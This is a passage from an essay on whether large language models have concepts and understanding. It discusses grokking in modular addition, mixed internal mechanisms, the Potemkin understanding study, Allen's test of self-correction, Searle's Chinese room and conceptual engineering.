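In *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, Pavlick (2023) asks instead whether language models could be good models of the human mind. If the representations of a text-only system did not measurably differ from those of a system with senses, there would be little reason to claim that grounding matters to this question. If they did differ, the two systems could not be equally good models of the mind, and new data from people should show which was better. Similarity studies suit this question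 well, but a system that is a poor model of the human mind could still have concepts, as an animal might.

The January 2026 talk *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* proposes testing AI systems with the methods scientists have long used to judge what animals, infants and people with brain injuries understand. It claims that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural intelligence, and that these patterns may reveal something essential to what we mean by "concept" that earlier research mostly overlooked.

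The reversal curse, in which a model can use a learned fact in one direction but not the other, looks like an example of such a pattern. Another may be that a model can rate a word as full of emotion yet seldom mention emotion when listing what the word brings to mind.

If models are this unusual, the results of tests designed for infants may not mean the same thing for models. A model that passes a test of categories may, unlike an infant, have been trained on a description of the experiment. A model may also fail for a different reason than an infant would, such as the order in which its training text presented a fact. Researchers would need to vary the materials and examine the model's internal states before interpreting either result.

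The talk's further suggestion concerns what "concept" means. Someone who can recognise a dog can generally also say what dogs are like, imagine one and draw conclusions about it. Psychologists could therefore study any of these abilities as a sign of the same concept, without deciding which were essential. Researchers studying a model that has only some of the abilities do have to decide, and they cannot do so from a correlation between two similarity tables.

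## Is having concepts enough for understanding?

A hospital's prescribing program stores the fact that a patient is allergic to penicillin and blocks any order for the drug. The record can be right or wrong, and it guides what the program does, so on most accounts it represents the allergy. Yet nobody thinks the program understands what an allergy is. One could object to the evidence about features in the same way:

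1. A system can have a state that represents a thing and guides its output without grasping what the thing is.
2. The evidence about features shows at most that language models have such states.
3. So the evidence does not show that the models understand anything.

The gap objection's first premise is hard to deny for a state as isolated as the hospital's record, though its second is more doubtful. The hospital's record does little except block prescriptions. But when researchers replaced Claude's internal representation of France with that of China, the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent often changed together.

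Objectors disagree about what a model would need, beyond concepts, to understand. The missing element may be consistency, since a model can define a rhyme scheme correctly and then write lines that don't rhyme. Followers of the philosopher Donald Davidson think a thinker must also be able to recognise that it has made a mistake. John Searle objected that a computer has no point of view from which its symbols mean anything. Experiments can do a great deal to settle the objection about consistency but almost nothing to settle Searle's.

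### Concepts, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz try to get from concepts to understanding in stages. They take understanding to be a grasp of connections, and distinguish three kinds by what a model connects. Conceptual understanding connects the different appearances and descriptions of one thing. State-of-the-world understanding connects features in ways that match the facts, for example Marie Curie to physics. It also includes tracking a situation as it changes, as Othello-GPT did with the board. A model has principled understanding when it stops relying on separate facts and uses a compact procedure that generates all of them.

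Their main example of principled understanding is a small network that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around at a fixed size. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 9 + 5 = 2. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on sums that wrap around at 113, such as 55 + 71 = 13, without giving it any rules.

The network first memorised its examples, answering all of them correctly but doing badly on sums the researchers had held back. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the new sums jumped to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. In these experiments it happened only when training also penalised large weights, which favours a single compact procedure over thousands of stored answers.

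The procedure treats numbers as rotations. The network represents the number a by the cosine and sine of the angle 2πka/113, where k is a whole number that sets how fast the angle turns. It adds two numbers by adding their angles, which needs only multiplication, addition and subtraction:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

It then scores every possible answer c, roughly as follows:

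score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

The sum runs over five values of k. For 55 + 71, the right answer is c = 13, so a + b − c is 113. Every angle is then a whole number of turns, and every cosine is 1. With k = 1 alone, the wrong answer 14 would score 0.998, too close to 1 to reliably distinguish it from 13. With k = 50, 14 would score −0.94, so using both values gives 13 a total of 2 and 14 a total of 0.06. But 15 would still get about 1.74, so it helps to use more than two values.

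The researchers checked this account by switching off parts of the network at different stages of training. Switching off the parts that perform the rotations left the network with only its memorised answers, and switching off the other parts left it with only the rotations. They found that the rotation procedure had formed before the jump in accuracy, which came when the penalty on weights removed the memorised answers.

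This is strong evidence that training on examples can produce a general procedure, but weaker evidence of understanding, because a pocket calculator also has a procedure that covers every sum. Beckmann and Queloz can reply that an engineer designed the calculator's procedure, whereas training produced the network's by compressing many facts into one rule. But the network can only add numbers. Someone who understood addition could also count apples and notice that a bill is too high.

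Beckmann and Queloz also distinguish the crystallised understanding that a model acquires in training from fluid understanding, the ability to work out a new principle on the spot. They report that models do poorly on ARC-AGI, a test of fluid understanding in which the solver must infer a puzzle's rule from a few examples. That result is out of date. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5 per cent on the original version (*Claude Opus 5*).

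### Several mechanisms at once

Unlike the network for modular addition, which was trained to do one thing, a large language model learns many ways to do almost everything. Beckmann and Queloz think this complicates their own case. They describe how an earlier Claude model adds 36 and 59. One mechanism estimates the sum at around 92, while others work out its final digits, including that it ends in 5. The model combines these results to get 95. It can answer factual questions in a similar way. When Claude completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the words "plays" and "sport" raise the activation of sports in general, including football, while the name raises the activation of basketball in particular.

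Some of these mechanisms apply general rules, some repeat memorised text, and others exploit shallow regularities, a combination Beckmann and Queloz call a "motley mix". Merullo and colleagues (2025) found a way to separate some of these parts by measuring how much small changes to particular weights worsen a model's predictions on average. Changes to weights used for many inputs worsen the average more than changes to weights used for only a few special cases. When the researchers removed the components used for few cases, the model lost much of its ability to recite text and answer factual questions from memory, but largely kept its ability to reason logically.

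A good mechanism can also lose out to a bad one. These two arguments have the same valid form:

- All apples are edible fruits. All edible fruits are fruits. So some apples are fruits.
- All apples are vegetations. All vegetations are institutions. So some apples are institutions.

Models are less likely to accept the second. Researchers found a circuit that processes the logical form correctly in both cases, but other mechanisms respond to how plausible the sentences are and can overwhelm it. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar effect in code-breaking. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51 per cent of the time when the hidden sentence was a probable piece of text, but only 13 per cent when it was improbable. Newer models that reason at length before answering do much better, though the probability of the answer still affects them.

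A language model's right answer does not show which mechanism produced it, and the model may have a good mechanism even when it answers wrongly. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, use this point to criticize how people judge understanding. If somebody explains clearly how a disease works, we expect them also to predict its course and notice a bad treatment, as though all these abilities came from one source. This expectation is usually correct for people, but a language model's explanation and prediction may come from largely separate mechanisms, so success at one is much weaker evidence about the other.

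Queloz and Beckmann acknowledge that people's minds also contain competing processes, but they argue that in people the relevant abilities go together reliably enough for us to treat a person as a single unit that understands or doesn't. They propose that a model, by contrast, understands something to the extent that it has sound mechanisms for it that operate reliably on the right occasions and control its output. The logic circuit is sound, but it fails to control the output whenever the plausibility of the sentences overrides it.

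### Potemkin understanding

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model that can define a concept can also use it. They named the failure to do so after Potemkin villages, façades built to look like real settlements. In their opening example, GPT-4o correctly explains that an ABAB rhyme scheme rhymes alternate lines, but then fills a gap in a poem with a word that doesn't rhyme.

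They begin with the reason that exams work for people. For them a concept is a set of rules for classifying things, such as poems that are haiku and poems that aren't. An interpretation f assigns 1 to everything that it counts as a valid instance or statement of the concept, and 0 to everything else. One interpretation, f*, is correct. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Somebody who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables, for example, will make the same mistake in every haiku they write. So there can be a small set S of test items, a keystone, such that for every interpretation f that a person might have:

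if f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

A person who correctly answers a small set of questions about a concept, called a keystone, has understood the concept. If models can interpret the concept in ways no person would, the same answers don't show that a model has understood it. A model has Potemkin understanding when it answers the keystone questions correctly but still interprets the concept incorrectly.

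The researchers used definitions as keystones. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and judged 94.2 per cent of the definitions correct. They then asked each model to classify examples of the concepts it had defined correctly, to generate examples that met certain constraints, and to edit examples so that they did or didn't fit the concept.

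| Model | Wrong when classifying | Wrong when generating | Wrong when editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| All seven models | 28% | 40% | 40% |

The classification figures are half those in the study, because Mancoridis and colleagues doubled theirs so that random guessing would score 1. The LessWrong forum post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* objects that the doubling makes the failures look worse than they are. The post also halves the figures for generating and editing, but the study mentions doubling only for classification.

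The post's more serious objection is that the study has no human baseline. Students often memorise a definition for an exam without being able to apply it, so a correct definition is not a reliable keystone even for people. Mancoridis and colleagues partly anticipated this. In a further analysis, they required several correct classifications as well as the definition, and found that performance on other items improved only modestly. They also gave examples of mistakes that, in their view, nobody who understood the concept would make. But they didn't test people on the same items, so they can't say how much larger the gap between defining and applying a concept is in models. The post's guess is that people would fail less often than the models did.

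Some of the items were also hard to mark. To test concepts of psychological bias, the researchers had behavioural scientists label 40 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Two people who understand the sunk cost fallacy could easily disagree about whether a stranger's complaint is an example of it.

The definition of Potemkin understanding has a deeper problem. It requires a model's interpretation to match the correct one on every possible item, so a single slip makes the two differ. By that standard, a poet who miscounts the syllables in one line has misunderstood haiku. Mancoridis and colleagues avoid this result by assuming that a person's interpretation is a fixed rule, either correct or systematically mistaken, but people who know the rule for haiku sometimes miscount. The comparison between people and models is fair only if the researchers treat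 occasional slips the same way in both.

A text-only model may also rhyme poorly because it receives tokens, which do not directly represent sounds. A person deaf from birth could learn to define a slant rhyme and still misjudge many examples, and we would attribute these errors to their lack of hearing. This doesn't explain the failures in game theory, which doesn't involve sound.

The study examined models released in 2024 and early 2025, so its rates may not hold for 2026 models. The same general pattern appeared in a newer test of a different ability. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares how well models recognise what a character in a story knows with how well they use this to predict or judge the character's behaviour. A story might say that a carton of milk has gone sour and that a shopper is carrying it to the till. A model may correctly say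 that the shopper doesn't know the milk is sour, and then predict that she will complain about it. On one set of such questions, the gap ranged from 21.0 to 71.9 percentage points. A Llama model had the widest gap, scoring 99.4 per cent on recognition and 27.5 per cent on application.

Adding help to the prompt closed part of the gap, and so did further training. Where help in the prompt was enough to improve performance, the model probably already had the ability but did not use it, as Queloz and Beckmann would expect. Improvements that required training are harder to interpret, because the training may have added the ability.

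Whether models apply concepts consistently enough is thus largely an empirical question. Researchers can measure how reliably a model applies a concept, compare it with people on the same items, and test whether it draws on shared internal states when it defines the concept and when it uses it. The results will differ between models and between concepts. They bear more directly on understanding than on whether the model has the concept, because on a view like Millikan's, a thinker can have a concept and still often misapply it.

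### Recognising one's own mistakes

Davidson thought that having beliefs takes more than being right or wrong. In "Rational Animals" (1982) he gave the example of someone who believes there is a coin in their pocket, finds the pocket empty and is surprised. To be surprised in this sense, the person must realise that their belief was false, so they need the concept of a belief and of the difference between what they believed and what is true. Davidson held that nobody can have beliefs without these concepts, and that people acquire them by using language with others about a world they share. He concluded that animals without language have no thoughts.

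Many philosophers find that conclusion hard to accept, since a young child seems to have beliefs about where the biscuits are long before having any about beliefs. Colin Allen proposed a less demanding test in 1999, in a paper on animal concepts. Pigeons can learn to sort photographs that contain trees from photographs that don't, but this alone might be no more than a trained response. Allen suggested that we can reasonably credit an animal with a concept of trees if it meets three conditions:

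- it systematically distinguishes some trees from some other things
- it can detect some of its own mistakes in doing so
- it can learn to make the distinction better because it detects them

An animal that corrects itself must have some standard for what counts as a tree, separate from its immediate response to what it sees. Allen offered passing the test as a good reason to attribute a concept, but did not claim that every creature with concepts would pass.

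Mancoridis and colleagues collected evidence that bears on the second condition, though for another purpose. They asked models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked them in a separate conversation whether the output was an example. In about 32 per cent of cases, GPT-4o's answer conflicted with what it had been asked to produce. For o3-mini, which reasons before it responds, the figure was under 2 per cent. Mancoridis and colleagues treat these conflicts as incoherence and as a sign that the models contain conflicting representations of the same idea.

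Some of the same conflicts count in a model's favour under Allen's test. When asked about the ABAB poem it had spoiled, GPT-4o said that the words did not rhyme, so it had detected a mistake. Suppose that two models each write 100 slant rhymes, 20 of them bad. The first rejects only the 20 bad ones, so it conflicts with itself in 20 per cent of cases. The second accepts all 100 and never conflicts with itself, but it does worse on Allen's test because it misses every mistake. To apply the test, researchers would need to know how many of a model's bad examples it rejects and how many of its good ones it accepts.

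Mancoridis and colleagues also had models write questions, answer them and grade their own answers. The grades were wrong by this standard in about 31 per cent of cases. Sometimes the answer was right and the mistake was in the grading, as when Claude correctly answered that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, but then did not endorse that answer. The researchers count this as a misunderstanding of the concept, but it could equally be a slip in counting generations.

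Allen's third condition requires an animal to learn because it has detected its own errors. This is harder for a model to meet, because a model normally keeps a correction only for the rest of the conversation. Further training could make the improvement last, but training on errors that somebody else had marked would not meet the condition.

Experiments can establish whether a model passes Allen's test. They could also show whether it has something like the concept of belief that Davidson required. The Llama model's results suggest a partial grasp at best, since the model could say what a character knew but could seldom use that information. Whether Davidson was right to require the concept of belief is a philosophical question. If he was wrong about children, his requirement is a poor reason to deny that models have concepts.

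### The Chinese room

In 1980, Searle imagined himself in a room with a rulebook, written in English, for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He looks up the shapes in the book and passes back the shapes it specifies, which the people outside read as sensible answers, though he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle argued that running a program cannot be enough for understanding, because a computer also only follows rules for manipulating symbols.

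The usual reply is that Searle is only one part of the room, and that the whole system, including the rulebook, understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the book and do everything in his head. He would then be the whole system, but he still would not understand Chinese. His critics respond that his head might then contain a second system that understands Chinese, even though he doesn't.

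Evidence about features does not help either side much. If the rulebook contained Claude's weights and Searle worked through the multiplications on paper, his figures would include a direction that became active whenever a question mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge, in any language. A researcher could change that direction, and the answers would change as predicted, but Searle still would not know that the questions were about a bridge. He could therefore accept every experiment on features, and every future success at applying concepts, without giving up his conclusion.

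Searle denied that meaning can come from the program alone. He thought the symbols in the Chinese room mean something to the people outside but nothing to anyone inside. He also held that minds depend on causal powers of the brain that running a program does not reproduce. A good theory of those powers might one day bear on the question, but it would have to come from the study of brains and consciousness. Tests of what language models can do show whether they give the right answers, and Searle already assumed that the room does.

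### Where to set the bar

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, defend the view that ChatGPT is a full cognitive agent, with beliefs, desires and an understanding of language. They argue that critics set too high a standard, and they advise readers to ignore the Chinese room argument. Many objections claim that models cannot think because they lack something, such as a body, a connection between words and the world, or an ability to feel. Cappelen and Dever reply either that thinking doesn't require the missing thing or that models have it.

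Inferring that something lacks a mental capacity because it performs poorly has been called the "Performance–Existence Fallacy." Young children ignore questions, make things up and blame imaginary friends, but nobody doubts that they have thoughts. Adults remember events that never happened. Aliens with perfect memories would make the same mistake if they concluded that people have no minds because we can't recall what we did 742 days ago.

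This is a good reply to anyone who infers from a bad rhyme that a model has no concept of rhyme. It is a weaker reply to the Potemkin study, which mainly claims that a correct definition is poor evidence that a model will use the concept correctly. Children's failures don't affect that claim, because it is about what we can infer from success. We credit children with thoughts despite their failures because so much of their other behaviour supports it, so the reply also depends on other evidence about models.

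Cappelen and Dever argue that when ChatGPT answers a question about the capital of France, we can observe that it understood the question, much as we observe this in a person. They also deny that mechanistic interpretability can reveal a model's mental states. Queloz and Beckmann agree with them that errors do not show an absence of understanding, but disagree that a correct answer is enough to show understanding. If the same answer can come from a sound mechanism or a shallow one, we can't tell which produced it from the answer alone. This may not matter for the capital of France, because the fact is so familiar, but it matters for a medical diagnosis in an unusual case, where a shallow mechanism is likely to fail.

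Another reply to the gap objection is that understanding comes in degrees. Someone who can reset a fuse understands electricity a little, an electrician understands it better, and a physicist understands it better still in some respects. If a model defines game-theoretic terms well and applies them correctly two times in three, we can say it partly understands them. This view fits both the complaint about consistency and the division into concepts, facts and principles. It does not answer Searle's complaint, because he thought the man in the room understood no Chinese at all, and following the rules faster or more accurately would not change that.

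### Carrying the word over to machines

The disagreement may also be partly about the word "understanding". *On Travelling Concepts* (Stokhof, 2025) treats understanding as a concept whose meaning may change as people take it from one setting to another. The meaning of "memory" has already changed in this way. When people say that a laptop has a large memory, they don't imply that it remembers things the way they remember a holiday. If "understanding" changes similarly, it could become true and ordinary to say that a model understands tax law, while the older question of whether it understands as a lawyer does remained open.

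Queloz and Beckmann want to make such a change deliberately by giving the word a sense that suits systems with many parallel mechanisms. Philosophers call this conceptual engineering, and Stokhof raises several difficulties for it in general. Somebody has to say what makes the new concept better, and philosophers have no obvious authority to do so. They must also persuade other people to use it.

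Queloz and Beckmann answer the first difficulty with a practical case. A doctor who has received a surprising diagnosis from a model must decide whether to trust it. A score of 95 per cent on a medical test isn't enough to decide this, because the model could have reached it partly through shortcuts that fail on unusual patients. The doctor needs to know whether the model's answer depends on how the disease's causes and symptoms are related. According to Queloz and Beckmann, someone who avoids the word "understanding" and asks only whether the model's pattern-matching follows the structure of the disease is still using the concept under another name.

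The argument shows that people need some way to tell reliable mechanisms from unreliable ones, but it is less clear that "understanding" is the best word for that distinction. A doctor who hears that a model understands a disease will probably assume, as she would with a colleague, that a model that can explain the disease can also be trusted to treat it. Using the word therefore encourages the inference that Queloz and Beckmann warn against.
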